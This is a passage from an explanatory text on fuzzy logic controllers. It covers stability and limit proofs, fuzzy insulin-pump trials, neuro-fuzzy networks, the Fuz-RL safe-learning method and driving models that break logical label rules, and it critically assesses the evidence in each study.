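Mamdani rules are closer to the way an expert talks, but tracing them is harder. Two rules recommend light braking at degree 0.4, but the overlay counts the shape only once, so deleting either rule would change nothing in this situation. The centre of gravity also causes an error on an open road. When "none" is the only set that applies, its centre lies at 0.33 m/s², so the car brakes at that rate although the only active rule is not to brake. Extending "none" symmetrically below zero fixes this.

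### Proving that a controller settles

Engineers can prove that such a controller has properties they could not see just by reading it. One is stability, which means that the system returns to its target after a disturbance. The standard method, from the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to look for a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the system runs. If such a function exists, the system must settle at the target.

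A fuzzy controller could hold a car's speed with two rules, where the error e is the speed above the target. One rule slows the car at a rate of 0.5e when the error is small, and the other slows it at 2e when the error is large. Any blend of the two slows it at ke, with k between 0.5 and 2. V = e² then falls at a rate of 2ke², which is at least e², so the error shrinks whatever membership functions the designer chose for "small" and "large".

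A controller that manages more than one quantity can be unstable even if each of its rules is stable by itself. Suppose a system has two errors, p and q. At each step, rule A changes (p, q) into (2q, 0) and rule B changes it into (0, 2p). Either rule alone removes both errors within two steps. But if B and A alternate, an error of (1, 0) becomes (0, 2) and then (4, 0), and the error keeps growing.

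In 1992 Kazuo Tanaka and Michio Sugeno published a condition that rules this out. The errors are written as a list of numbers x, and rule i changes x into Aᵢx, where Aᵢ is a matrix. The designer looks for one matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx is positive for every x other than zero and falls under each rule separately. If one P works for all the rules, V also falls under every blend of them, because V is bowl-shaped, meaning that its value at a blend of points is never greater than the same blend of its values at those points. Software can search for P efficiently. If it finds none, the system may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

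The proof holds only if the matrices describe the car or chemical plant correctly and the rules don't change. Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide (2025), in *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control*, review controllers that add and change their own rules while running. They cite one that provably stays stable and keeps its commands within bounds, but they consider it risky to let such a controller start from scratch where safety matters. They suggest keeping a cautious conventional controller in charge while the new one learns by observing, and testing each new rule in simulation before it takes effect.

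### Proving that a controller keeps a stated limit

A stable controller can still break a limit on its way to the target, so engineers need a separate check for limits. Suppose the braking controller must brake at no less than 5 m/s² whenever the gap is 18 metres or less and the closing speed is 6 m/s or more. With the product t-norm, and with s for the degree of "short" and f for the degree of "fast", the four rules reduce to

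braking = 3s + 3f + 2sf.

This rises with both s and f, so braking is weakest at the edge of the region, at 18 metres and 6 m/s. The controller brakes at only 4.32 m/s² there, which does not meet the requirement. Raising the short-slow figure from 3 to 6 adds 3 × 0.24 = 0.72 and brings the braking to 5.04. The formula becomes 6s + 3f − sf, which still rises with both degrees, so the requirement now holds for every input in the region. The drawback is that a car following 10 metres behind another at the same speed now brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 3.

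*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (Ernest, Arnett and Phillips, 2023) does this with a larger system of 150 fuzzy rules, which controls six marines, a medical aircraft and a tank against 16 attackers in the video game StarCraft II. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, tuned the rules over 9,000 simulated battles. The team then wrote four requirements and tested the controller against them with a model checker, a program that either proves that no input breaks a requirement or returns an input that does.

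| Requirement | After training | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Give very low healing priority to a healthy marine who is not under attack | Broken: a priority of 0.3, where the limit was 0.25 | Holds, after a change to one rule |
| Give very low priority to a nearly dead target that another marine has already chosen | Holds | No repair needed |
| Do not let the tank's blast hit a wounded marine unless the shot does very high damage to the enemy | Broken: a firing score of 0.55, where the limit was 0.50 | Holds, after lower scores for shot safety |
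| Never let the blast hit any marine | Broken | Holds, but the team loses its test battle |

The healing repair shows the value of readable rules. The checker's counterexample was a marine with full health and no incoming damage. Only one rule covers that case, and the team changed its healing priority from "low" to "very low". In a test battle with two marines, the original controller healed the less injured one first and the other died, while both survived with the repaired rule.

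The tank's behavior depended heavily on how the requirement was worded. The third requirement protects marines with 15% to 40% health, but not those below 15%. In its test battle, the repaired controller met this requirement even though it fired on a group of attackers and killed a nearly dead marine among them. The strict version in the last row prevents this, but the tank then held its fire while the attackers killed every marine. To write any of these requirements, the team also had to replace words such as "very low" with exact cut-offs, which brings back the sharp thresholds that fuzzy sets were supposed to soften.

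The proofs cover only the controller's commands. They leave out how the game responds, so they can't show that any marine survives a battle. Ernest and colleagues say the next step is to include the game's dynamics, which they expect to be much harder. All three work for Thales, which sells the software they used, and they could not share the trained controller openly, so it is difficult for outsiders to repeat the check.

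### Does fuzzy control work only because it is small?

Leite and colleagues recall that Rudolf Kalman, a founder of modern control theory, found fuzzy control unconvincing in 1972 because nobody had shown that it could solve important problems. Later results answered his objection, including simulations in which a fuzzy controller tracked moving targets about as well as a method based on the Kalman filter.

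The computer scientist Charles Elkan made a deeper criticism in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1993). He accepted that fuzzy controllers work and asked why, since he thought their logic was faulty. His formal argument assumes the usual fuzzy formulas for AND, OR and NOT, and that statements equivalent in ordinary logic must have the same degree of truth. For example, "the gap is short or not short" and "the speed is fast or not fast" are equivalent in ordinary logic because both are always true. But if "short" has degree 0.75 and "fast" has degree 0.6, the fuzzy formulas give the two statements degrees of 0.75 and 0.6. The results match only if the degrees of "short" and "fast" are equal or add up to 1, so Elkan's assumptions rule out almost all combinations of degrees.

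Defenders of fuzzy logic, including Zadeh, replied that fuzzy logic never accepted this assumption. It works with degrees of truth and deliberately allows "short or not short" to be less than completely true. They were right. The braking controller, for example, never replaces a statement with one that is equivalent in ordinary logic.

Elkan's practical argument is harder to dismiss. He observed that fuzzy controllers usually had fewer than 100 rules, which led directly from measurements to actions. In MYCIN, the conclusions of some rules became inputs to others, and the choice of t-norm matters much more over a long chain of rules. Elkan concluded that fuzzy controllers work because they are small and shallow, and that larger ones would run into the same problems as other expert systems.

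The StarCraft system partly supports him. It has only 150 rules because its designers split it into small units with two inputs each, and only the tank's units feed into one another. A single unit with all ten inputs would need about 39 million rules. The team cut this to about 4 million to fit it in memory, but that version performed far worse after the same training. Ojha, Abraham and Snasel note in *Heuristic Design of Fuzzy Inference Systems* that splitting a system this way is the usual remedy for too many rules. However, it limits what the controller can express. A version that merged the tank's three units into one, with 625 rules instead of 75, eventually performed slightly better.

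But a small rule set is an advantage for safety. The braking proof above took a few lines because the controller had only four rules. Zadeh later described fuzzy and conventional control as mostly complementary. A small fuzzy controller can turn a few measured quantities into an action that engineers can check, although it can't recognise a pedestrian in a camera image.

### Fuzzy logic in an insulin pump

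Blood sugar is one such quantity. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Too little leads to high glucose and long-term damage, while too much can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure or coma. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin reports glucose every few minutes and a program adjusts the insulin pump, but the user still has to tell the program about meals. Stability matters here but isn't enough, because a controller could bring glucose back to its target every time and still let it fall dangerously low on the way.

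*New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) describes the main types of program. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller responds to how far glucose is from the target, how far it has been off over time, and how fast it is changing. A fuzzy controller uses approximate rules based on diabetes clinicians' practical knowledge. According to *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system*, these rules use the glucose level, its rate of change and its acceleration.

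The FLAIR trial (Fuzzy Logic Automated Insulin Regulation) compared two pumps made by Medtronic. The older MiniMed 670G uses a PID controller. The newer one, later sold as the 780G, adds fuzzy logic to the PID controller. *A comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults* (Bergenstal, Nimri and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The trial enrolled 113 people aged 14 to 29, an age group that often has trouble controlling glucose, at seven clinics in the United States, Germany, Israel and Slovenia. Each person used each system for 12 weeks, in random order, and knew which one they were using.

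The table also includes figures from Boughton and Hovorka, Cai's *Study Compares MiniMed 780G and MiniMed 670G Algorithms*, and Healio's *Next-generation artificial pancreas user-friendly option for teens with type 1 diabetes* (2020). HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months.

| | Before the trial | Older system (PID) | Newer system (PID + fuzzy logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
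| Time in target range, 70–180 mg/dL | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Daytime above 180 mg/dL | 42% | 37% | 34% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | – | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.46% |
| HbA1c | 7.9% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Time in automatic mode | – | 75% | 86% |
| Severe lows | – | 0 | 1, which the investigators judged unrelated to the treatment |

The newer system kept people in range for about an hour more each day. It cut daytime highs by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.0), or about half an hour, without adding lows. The formal test for lows was lenient because it allowed the newer system up to 2 percentage points more time below 54 mg/dL, while people using the older one spent only 0.5% of their time there. A system that caused several times as much dangerously low glucose could have passed. The measured difference was far smaller and slightly favoured the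 newer system.

### What caused the improvement

The trial's results can't be credited to the fuzzy logic alone, because the newer system differed from the older one in other ways too. The older system, the 670G, has a fixed target of 120 mg/dL. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fuzzy Logic Automated Insulin Regulation (FLAIR)*, the trial's registry entry, shows that investigators could lower the newer system's target to 100 mg/dL. A lower target should reduce high readings by itself.

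The newer system also gives automatic correction doses, which are extra insulin when glucose is too high, while the older one adjusts only the slow background supply. Correction and meal doses together made up 64% of insulin on the newer system and 49% on the older one. Richard Bergenstal, who led the trial, told Healio that he was most surprised by how important the automatic corrections were, and that some other pumps also have them.

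The two explanations are hard to separate here. McDermid (2020), in *FLAIR*, reports that the correction doses come from an algorithm called MD-Logic, which is the fuzzy part. Fuzzy logic may therefore have helped by deciding on the corrections, but a pump can also calculate a correction with an ordinary formula. Separating the effects would take a third group whose pumps had the same targets and correction doses without fuzzy rules, and FLAIR had no such group.

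People also used automatic mode more with the newer system, 86% of the time compared with 75%. The older system raised time in range by 6 points, and if the benefit of automation is proportional to the time it is on, 86% use would have raised it by about 7. Greater use would then explain roughly one of the four points between the systems.

Even the label is uncertain. The registry entry describes the newer controller as PID plus fuzzy logic, while Boughton and Hovorka list it simply as a PID controller. And neither pump contained a deep network, so FLAIR can't show whether fuzzy rules make one safer. (Trials of neural-network insulin controllers come up later, with runtime supervisors.)

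An earlier trial used MD-Logic on its own. *Coming of age*, a review of artificial-pancreas research, reports that during one night at a diabetes camp, 56 young people had 7 episodes of low glucose with the automatic system, compared with 22 with a pump that had a sensor but no automatic control. This is evidence that a fuzzy controller can dose insulin safely for a night under supervision, but not that it works better than other kinds of controller.

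### The pivotal trial and later evidence

The main safety trial of the newer system, reported by Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022) in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, had no comparison group. It followed 157 people aged 14 to 75 for about two weeks without automatic corrections and then about 90 days with them. Time in range rose from 68.8% to 74.5%, with the largest gain among adolescents (62.4% to 72.7%). Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.3% to 2.3%, and average HbA1c fell from 7.5% to 7.0%. Some of the change could come from the attention people receive in a trial.

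Reassuringly, nobody had a severe low during those 90 days. But 157 people for 90 days amounts to only about 39 years of use, so the true rate could still be as high as one severe low per 13 years of use, at 95% confidence. The risk for someone who will wear a pump for decades therefore remains quite uncertain.

Later studies mostly support the benefit. *Six-Month Effectiveness of Advanced vs. Standard Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Tornese, Buzzurro and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 young users of the newer pump with 20 users of the older one, without assigning the pumps at random. After six months, HbA1c was 7.1% with the newer pump and 7.7% with the older one. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System* tested the pump with a newer sensor, again without a control group. Time in range rose from 54.4% to 71.4% in children and adolescents and from 66.5% to 80.2% in adults. Time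 below 70 mg/dL rose slightly in the younger group, from 1.6% to 1.9%.

The evidence for automated insulin delivery is much stronger than the evidence for any one control algorithm. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Edris, Mohamad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with 888 children and adolescents. In the trials whose main measure was time in range, automated systems raised it by 8.7 to 12.4 percentage points compared with non-automated treatment, without increasing time with low blood glucose. These trials used five different control algorithms. The review excludes comparisons between automated systems, so it can't be used to rank them, but the gains it reports are two to three times the four-point difference between the two pumps in FLAIR.

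Bombaci, Passanisi and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents*, note that there was still no strong evidence that the benefit lasts beyond a year, although the pump was on sale in more than 40 countries. The main trials also excluded the people at greatest risk. FLAIR excluded anyone who had had an episode of severe low blood glucose in the previous six months, and Carlson and colleagues excluded people who do not notice when their glucose is falling. A dosing error is most dangerous for this second group because they may get no warning before they lose consciousness.

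## Neural networks built from fuzzy rules

The designer of a fuzzy controller chooses its sets and rules by hand or, as in the StarCraft system, uses a genetic algorithm to search for good ones. A neuro-fuzzy network does a fuzzy controller's calculation in the layers of a neural network, so ordinary training can tune the rules from examples. *Survey on Deep Fuzzy Systems in regression applications* (Júnior, Mendes and colleagues, 2022) presents combinations of fuzzy rules and deep learning as a way to balance accuracy and interpretability. But training optimizes only for accuracy, so it can produce rules that people misread.

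### ANFIS, layer by layer

Jang (1993), in *ANFIS*, introduced the best-known design, the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system. Its five layers carry out the steps of a Takagi-Sugeno controller. Suppose again that a car is 18 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second. The fuzzy sets now have smooth bell-shaped curves, which suit gradient descent because they have no corners:

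degree = exp(−(x − c)² / 2σ²),

where c is the centre, at which the degree is 1, and σ is the width. Let "short" have its centre at 0 metres and "long" at 36 metres, both with a width of 18. Let "slow" have its centre at 0 m/s and "fast" at 10 m/s, both with a width of 5.

| Layer | Short, fast | Short, slow | Long, fast | Long, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Membership degrees of the two conditions | 0.61 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.49 | 0.61 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.49 |
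| 2. Rule strength (their product) | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 3. Strength divided by the sum of all strengths | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4. Result times the rule's braking figure (8, 3, 3 or 0) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

The fifth layer adds up the last row to get 3.9 m/s². In the full design, each rule ends in a formula such as "a × gap + b × closing speed + c" instead of a fixed number.

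During training, gradient descent tunes the centres and widths of the fuzzy sets, of which there are eight here. The output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the rule formulas, so the original method can fit those numbers more directly with a Kalman filter. Later versions often use gradient descent for them too. Neither procedure changes which sets appear in which rule.

Jang used the network to model nonlinear functions, to identify parts of a control system while it was running, and to predict a chaotic time series. Jang and Sun, in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, later described neural networks and fuzzy models as two cases of one framework, which they call adaptive networks. The shared framework explains why the same training methods work on both, but it doesn't show that the trained rules stay readable.

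### How training can spoil a word

Suppose a training example for this situation has a braking target of 4.4 m/s² instead of 3.9. Raising the short-fast figure from 8 to 9.7 would meet that target, and an engineer would correctly read the change as "brake harder".

Moving the centre of "short" from 0 to 15.6 metres would also achieve it. A gap of 18 metres would then be short to degree 0.99, but a gap of zero only to degree 0.69. The rule would still contain the word "short", but the word would no longer describe the set. At the same closing speed and a gap of zero, the car would brake at 5.3 m/s² instead of 5.5.

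The loss is the same for both changes because it measures only the braking error. In practice, gradient descent moves all the numbers a little at each step, so the meaning of a word drifts gradually. A designer can prevent this by fixing the centres or limiting how far they can move, though this may reduce accuracy.

In *Reinforcement learning with Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy systems*, Zander, van Oostendorp and Bede (2023) plotted fuzzy sets before and after training on a simple curve-fitting task. Some sets became wider and others narrower, and one rule ended up with almost no influence. The team considers this an advantage because an engineer can see from the plot which rule is superfluous. The engineer does have to inspect the curves, though, because the wording of the rules stays the same.

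The same team built another system, which played a video game about shooting asteroids, and kept the words in its rules intact. Its inputs were named quantities, such as the distance and angle to the nearest threat, and training changed only the rule outputs. Training improved only slightly on the hand-tuned version, but the system won a 2022 competition in explainable AI.

### Fuzzy rules on top of an image network

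A camera image has thousands of pixels, and no single pixel represents a concept like "short gap". *DCNFIS* (Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the final layers of an ordinary image network with a modified ANFIS. The remaining layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. They turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, which the ANFIS takes as input.

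The fuzzy part has one rule for each class of image. A rule for sandals might be "IF feature 1 is near 0.4 AND feature 2 is near 1.7 AND ..., THEN the image shows a sandal", with a condition for every feature. The product of so many degrees can be too small for a computer to represent, so the team uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The score for a class is

score = −½ Σ β(x − μ)² + Σ Wx + b.

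Here x is a feature, μ is the centre of its fuzzy set, and β is larger for narrower sets. The first sum is the logarithm of the rule's strength, and the rest is the rule's output formula. A final softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Gradient descent can train the convolutional layers and the rules together.

The team compared this design with four ordinary networks (LeNet, ResNet, Wide ResNet and Xception) on five datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

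| Dataset | Base network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet | 99.57% | 99.59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet | 94.64% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 73.11% | 73.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 93.13% | 93.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 96.62% | 96.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 78.50% | 77.53% |
| ImageNet | Xception, only the final part retrained | 75.99% | 77.62% |
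| ImageNet | Xception, trained from scratch | 67.92% | 75.18% |

On the four smaller datasets, the fuzzy rules made little difference to accuracy. Only two differences were statistically significant, those for ResNet on CIFAR-10 and Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, and both favoured the ordinary network.

The large gain on ImageNet is less convincing. The team left out dropout, a standard technique that helps a network perform on new images, because no version of it existed for their fuzzy layer. Xception's developers had used dropout and reported higher accuracy. The fuzzy classifier also adds about 4 million parameters, and the team suspects they explain the gain. The experiment shows that a fuzzy layer can handle 1,000 classes, but not that fuzzy rules improve accuracy.

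### What the rules explain when the features have no names

A trained ANFIS translates directly into rules, but Yeganejou and colleagues point out that the rules describe only its direct inputs. Here those inputs are the 2,048 features that Xception supplies, so every rule has 2,048 conditions such as "feature 812 is near 0.3". Nobody knows what such a condition means in a picture.

The team explains the rules with pictures instead:

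1. Assign each training image to the rule that fires most strongly for it.
2. In each group, find the medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others.
3. Compute a saliency map of the medoid, which marks the pixels that most affect the network's decision.
4. Compare the saliency map of a new image with those of the medoids.

For 18 misclassified clothing images, the saliency maps looked more like the medoid of the class the network had wrongly chosen than the medoid of the correct class. The method also exposed a fault in how the images were prepared. The maps for shoes showed the faint outline of a top because a common preparation step subtracts the average image from every picture, and so many of the clothes are tops that the average image looks like one. Removing the step raised test accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

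This is good evidence that the pictures can help with debugging, but engineers can make saliency maps for ordinary networks too. The fuzzy rules only determined which images served as representatives.

Those representatives can also be misleading. The class "T-shirt/Top" includes sleeveless tops, but its medoid is a T-shirt. The team picked out 32 sleeveless tops that looked little like the medoid, and the network classified 31 of them correctly, so the medoid doesn't explain how the network recognises a sleeveless top. The team had not yet tested the explanations on users.

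Another problem is that the score formula doesn't determine where a fuzzy set lies. For a single feature with β = 1, setting μ = 2, W = 0 and b = 0 gives the score −½(x − 2)². Setting μ = 0, W = 2 and b = −2 gives −½x² + 2x − 2, which is the same function. The rule's condition can therefore be "the feature is near 2" or "the feature is near 0" with no effect on the classification. Since the firing strengths depend on μ, two networks that classify every image identically could produce different medoids.

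Zander and colleagues had the same difficulty with unnamed features on a much smaller task, CartPole, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. They fed the output of a small neural network into ANFIS rules and compared the result with an ordinary network of almost equal size (17,407 and 17,410 parameters). Both learned the task, and the fuzzy version was sometimes faster or more stable. CartPole has only four inputs, all easy to name, such as the pole's angle. But the neural network mixes them before they reach the rules, and the team concedes that it cannot tell exactly which inputs each rule relates to.

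### Too many rules, or rules too weak to matter

Named inputs don't help if there are too many rules to read. If each input has three labels and every combination gets its own rule, ten inputs require 59,049 rules, and for 1,600 inputs the number of rules has more than 760 digits. Developers therefore fix the number of rules in advance, as Yeganejou and colleagues did with one per class. Some inputs may then fit none of the rules well.

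*Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (Hostetter and Chi, 2025) uses training to choose the conditions of a fixed number of rules. For every rule and input, the network keeps a score for each available set, such as "cold" and "hot" for a temperature, and the rule uses the set with the highest score. Gradient descent can't work with an all-or-nothing choice, so during training the method calculates gradients as if the choice were gradual. One variant adds random noise to the scores so that training covers more combinations.

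If an input fits no existing fuzzy set well enough, the method adds a new one. It can wait for several batches of data and place the new set's centre at the average of the badly fitting inputs. This improves coverage, but the new set has no name.

The pair tested the method on seven scenarios from the video game DOOM. Four convolutional layers turned each screen image into 1,600 features, and 64 to 256 rules used these to choose an action. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with the same algorithm. They ran 720 trials of each type of network to find good settings. The table gives the average score of the best trial, where higher is better.

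| Scenario | Ordinary network | Neuro-fuzzy network |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot a stationary monster with a pistol | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Shoot a stationary monster with a rocket launcher | 58.4 | 37.2 |
| Hit a moving monster with a single rocket | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Hold off monsters from one side | 27.2 | 25.4 |
| Hold off monsters from all sides | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Dodge fireballs | 481 | 521 |
| Survive on an acid floor by collecting medical kits | 2,100 | 1,992 |

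The neuro-fuzzy network scored higher than the ordinary network in three scenarios and lower in four. Its large deficit with the rocket launcher was statistically significant, but its small leads with the pistol and against the moving monster were not. It was meant to perform comparably to the ordinary network, and in most scenarios it did.

With 1,600 conditions per rule, a rule's strength can become too small to compute with. If every condition holds to degree 0.9, the product is about 10⁻⁷³. At degree 0.5, it is so small that a computer normally rounds it to zero, and the normalisation step can then divide zero by zero. Logarithms solve this, but small differences between rules still add up over many conditions, so one rule can determine the output on its own. Hostetter and Chi credit *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks* (2021) for identifying this second problem.

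Suppose rule A fits better than rule B by 0.02 per condition on the logarithmic scale. With 10 conditions, the total difference is 0.2, and A gets 55% of the combined weight. With 1,600 conditions, the difference is 32, and A outweighs B by about 80 trillion to one. The final answer then depends on a single rule, and the system loses the main advantage of fuzzy control, which is blending rules.

The earlier paper addresses this by averaging over the conditions instead of adding them up, so A gets 50.5% in both cases. Hostetter and Chi object that this makes the rules nearly indistinguishable, especially when there are hundreds of them, so they also offer a step that rescales the strengths to bring out the differences.

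Averaging also changes what AND means, because it replaces the product of n degrees with its nth root. If 1,599 conditions are completely true and one is true only to degree 0.001, the product is 0.001 and the rule hardly fires, but the root is 0.996 and the rule fires almost fully. Anyone who reads AND in the usual way would misjudge this rule, which could be dangerous if the nearly false condition were "no pedestrian ahead".

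Hostetter and Chi also tried a formula that sets negligible strengths to exactly zero, so a reader can ignore most of the rules. In three of the seven scenarios, the best network used this formula. Each remaining rule still has conditions on 1,600 unnamed features.

### A benchmark on small tables of data

Named inputs are easier to keep when the data are a table with a few columns. In *Gradient-Optimized Fuzzy Classifier*, Sieverding, Steffen and Cohen (2025) trained a fuzzy classifier by gradient descent on five public datasets of this kind. They divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, and the accuracies below are averages.

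| Dataset | Cases | Fuzzy rules | Fuzzy classifier | Ordinary neural network | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit risk | 1,000 | 85 | 80.6% | 64.4% | 78.0% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 202 | 98.9% | 92.3% | 97.9% |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 128 | 95.3% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 300 | 87.6% | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Wine | 178 | 300 | 100% | 97.8% | 100% |

The fuzzy classifier did best on three datasets, tied on wine and lost clearly on cars. Training took between 4 and 17 seconds on average. The team attributes the poor result on cars to inputs that are already categories, such as "low" and "high", which leave nothing for fuzzy sets to soften.

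The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table because the team took the other methods' scores from the dataset website instead of running those methods on the same splits. The neural network's 64.4% on credit risk is a particularly poor baseline, since 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks and a program that always answered "good" would do better.

The rule counts also undermine the claim that such models are interpretable. The classifier used 300 rules for 178 wines, so there were more rules to read than wines. Sieverding and colleagues present linguistic rules as a source of explanations but did not measure whether anyone understood them. They also report only overall accuracy, which doesn't separate missed cancers from false alarms.

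### Fuz-RL and the measurement of safety

A system can score well and have readable rules without being safe, and most of this work tested only the scores. The exception is *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which counted how often its systems broke stated limits.

| Study | Performance | Readability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeganejou and colleagues | Accuracy on images | Example images and saliency maps, judged by the team | Not measured |
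| Zander and colleagues | Game scores | Plots of the fuzzy sets, judged by the team | Not measured |
| Hostetter and Chi | Game scores | A formula that leaves fewer rules active | Not measured |
| Sieverding and colleagues | Accuracy and training time | Claimed, not measured | Not measured |
| Wan and colleagues | Reward | No readable rules | Share of constraint violations |

Fuz-RL is an addition to safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error but also incurs a cost when it breaks a constraint, and must keep the total cost within a budget. The agent learns to predict future rewards and costs, but noisy sensors or a change in a drone's weight can make these predictions too optimistic. Fuz-RL adds ten levels of noise to the agent's observations, makes a prediction at each level, and combines the predictions cautiously.

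The combination uses a fuzzy measure, which gives a weight to every group of scenarios. A group's weight can differ from the sum of its members' weights. A fuzzy measure is not a fuzzy set and involves no words such as "short". Suppose two scenarios, mild and strong noise, have a weight of 0.3 each but 1 together, and the predicted reward is 100 under mild noise and 40 under strong noise. The Choquet integral starts from the lower value, which the agent gets in either case, and adds only 0.3 of the extra 60. The result is 58, compared with an ordinary average of 70. For costs, the method gives more weight to the higher value.

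Wan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, this is equivalent to preparing for the worst case within a range of disturbances. However, their algorithm may not achieve this worst-case preparation. A neural network produces the individual weights through a softmax, which makes them add to 1. In the paper's formula, two scenarios with weights w₁ and w₂ have a joint weight of w₁ + w₂ + λw₁w₂, which must also be 1, so λ has to be 0. λ also has to be 0 when there are ten scenarios.

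The paper notes that λ = 0 gives an ordinary probability. The Choquet integral is then a weighted average, which is cautious only if the network gives the bad scenarios large weights. Unless the released code differs from the description, the results provide little evidence about fuzzy measures. They may come from training on noisy versions of each situation.

The main tests used four simulated tasks: steadying a small drone or a pole on a cart, and making each follow a path. The team disturbed the observations, the actions or the simulated physics. They added Fuz-RL to three existing safe-learning algorithms (PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and CPPO), for 36 comparisons, each averaged over 10 episodes and 10 random starts.

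| Change after adding Fuz-RL | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of constraint violations | 29 | 5 | 2 |
| Reward | 31 | 0 | 5 |

On average, the share of violations fell from 34% to 27%. In one of the larger improvements, CPPO's violations in the drone path task with noisy observations fell from 77% to 47%, while its reward rose from 152 to 168. PPO-Lagrangian's violations in the same setting fell from 48% to 28%, but its reward also fell, from 218 to 200. The team also compared PPO-Lagrangian with and without Fuz-RL on four navigation tasks from another simulator, Safety-Gymnasium.

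Violations did fall in simulation, but a drone that still breaks its limits in more than a quarter of cases is not safe to fly near people. An existing robust method, RAMU, did about as well on violations. Fuz-RL had fewer in only 52.8% of the comparisons, although it earned more reward in 83.3%. Wan and colleagues add that their method scales poorly to tasks where the agent must track many quantities at once.

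## Making a network obey logical constraints

Training can tune the rules in a neuro-fuzzy network, but the network's output can still contradict an accepted rule, such as "a traffic light is not red and green at the same time". A constraint penalty during training makes such outputs less likely, and a constraint layer after the network's computation rules them out, but with either method the network can still give the wrong colour.

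### How often driving models broke written rules

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, measured how often video networks break such rules. They started from 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which road users and traffic lights have boxes drawn around them. Each box has some of 41 labels, which name the agent (such as a bus), its actions (such as braking) and its location (such as a junction). The team wrote 243 rules about which labels can go together:

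- 214 rules exclude a pair of labels, such as red light and green light.
- 27 rules say what a label implies. For example, if something is crossing the road, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist.
- 2 rules require a label to be present. Every box must have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location.

About 2.2 trillion sets of labels are possible, and only about 5 million of them satisfy every rule.

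The team then tested six leading video models of the time. These models give each label a score between 0 and 1 and assign the label if its score is above a threshold. The team counted a prediction, meaning the set of labels for one box, as a violation if it broke at least one of the 243 rules. More than 90% of predictions were violations at a threshold of 0.1, and the figure reached 99% at a threshold of 0.9.

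These numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because many of the violations may have been missing labels rather than contradictions. A box with no labels breaks both of the rules that require a label, and a model with a high threshold assigns few labels. Most predictions broke about two rules, the same number as a box with no labels. But all six models labelled some lights as both red and green, which is a contradiction. Better accuracy did not always mean fewer violations, as the RCGRU model was more accurate than the C2D model but broke more rules.

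The finding dates from 2022 and doesn't describe today's driving systems. More recent experiments on other tasks, described below, show that ordinary networks still break rules in 4% to 94% of cases, depending on the task.

### A penalty for breaking the rule

Suppose a network gives a light a score of 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green. With a threshold of 0.5, it assigns both labels. The rule forbids "red AND green", so the designer can use the degree to which "red AND green" is true, which depends on the t-norm, as the penalty.

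Training lowers the penalty by following its gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes with each score. Here r is the red score and g is the green score.

- **Product.** The penalty is rg. Its derivative is g = 0.7 for red and r = 0.8 for green, so training pushes both scores down, and green slightly harder.
- **Łukasiewicz.** The penalty is r + g − 1 as long as this is positive. Both derivatives are 1, so training pushes both scores down equally.
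- **Minimum.** The penalty is the smaller score, here g. Its derivative is 1 for green and 0 for red, so training pushes down only green.

| t-norm | Penalty | Push on red | Push on green | Red and green after a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 and 0.62 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 and 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 and 0.60 |

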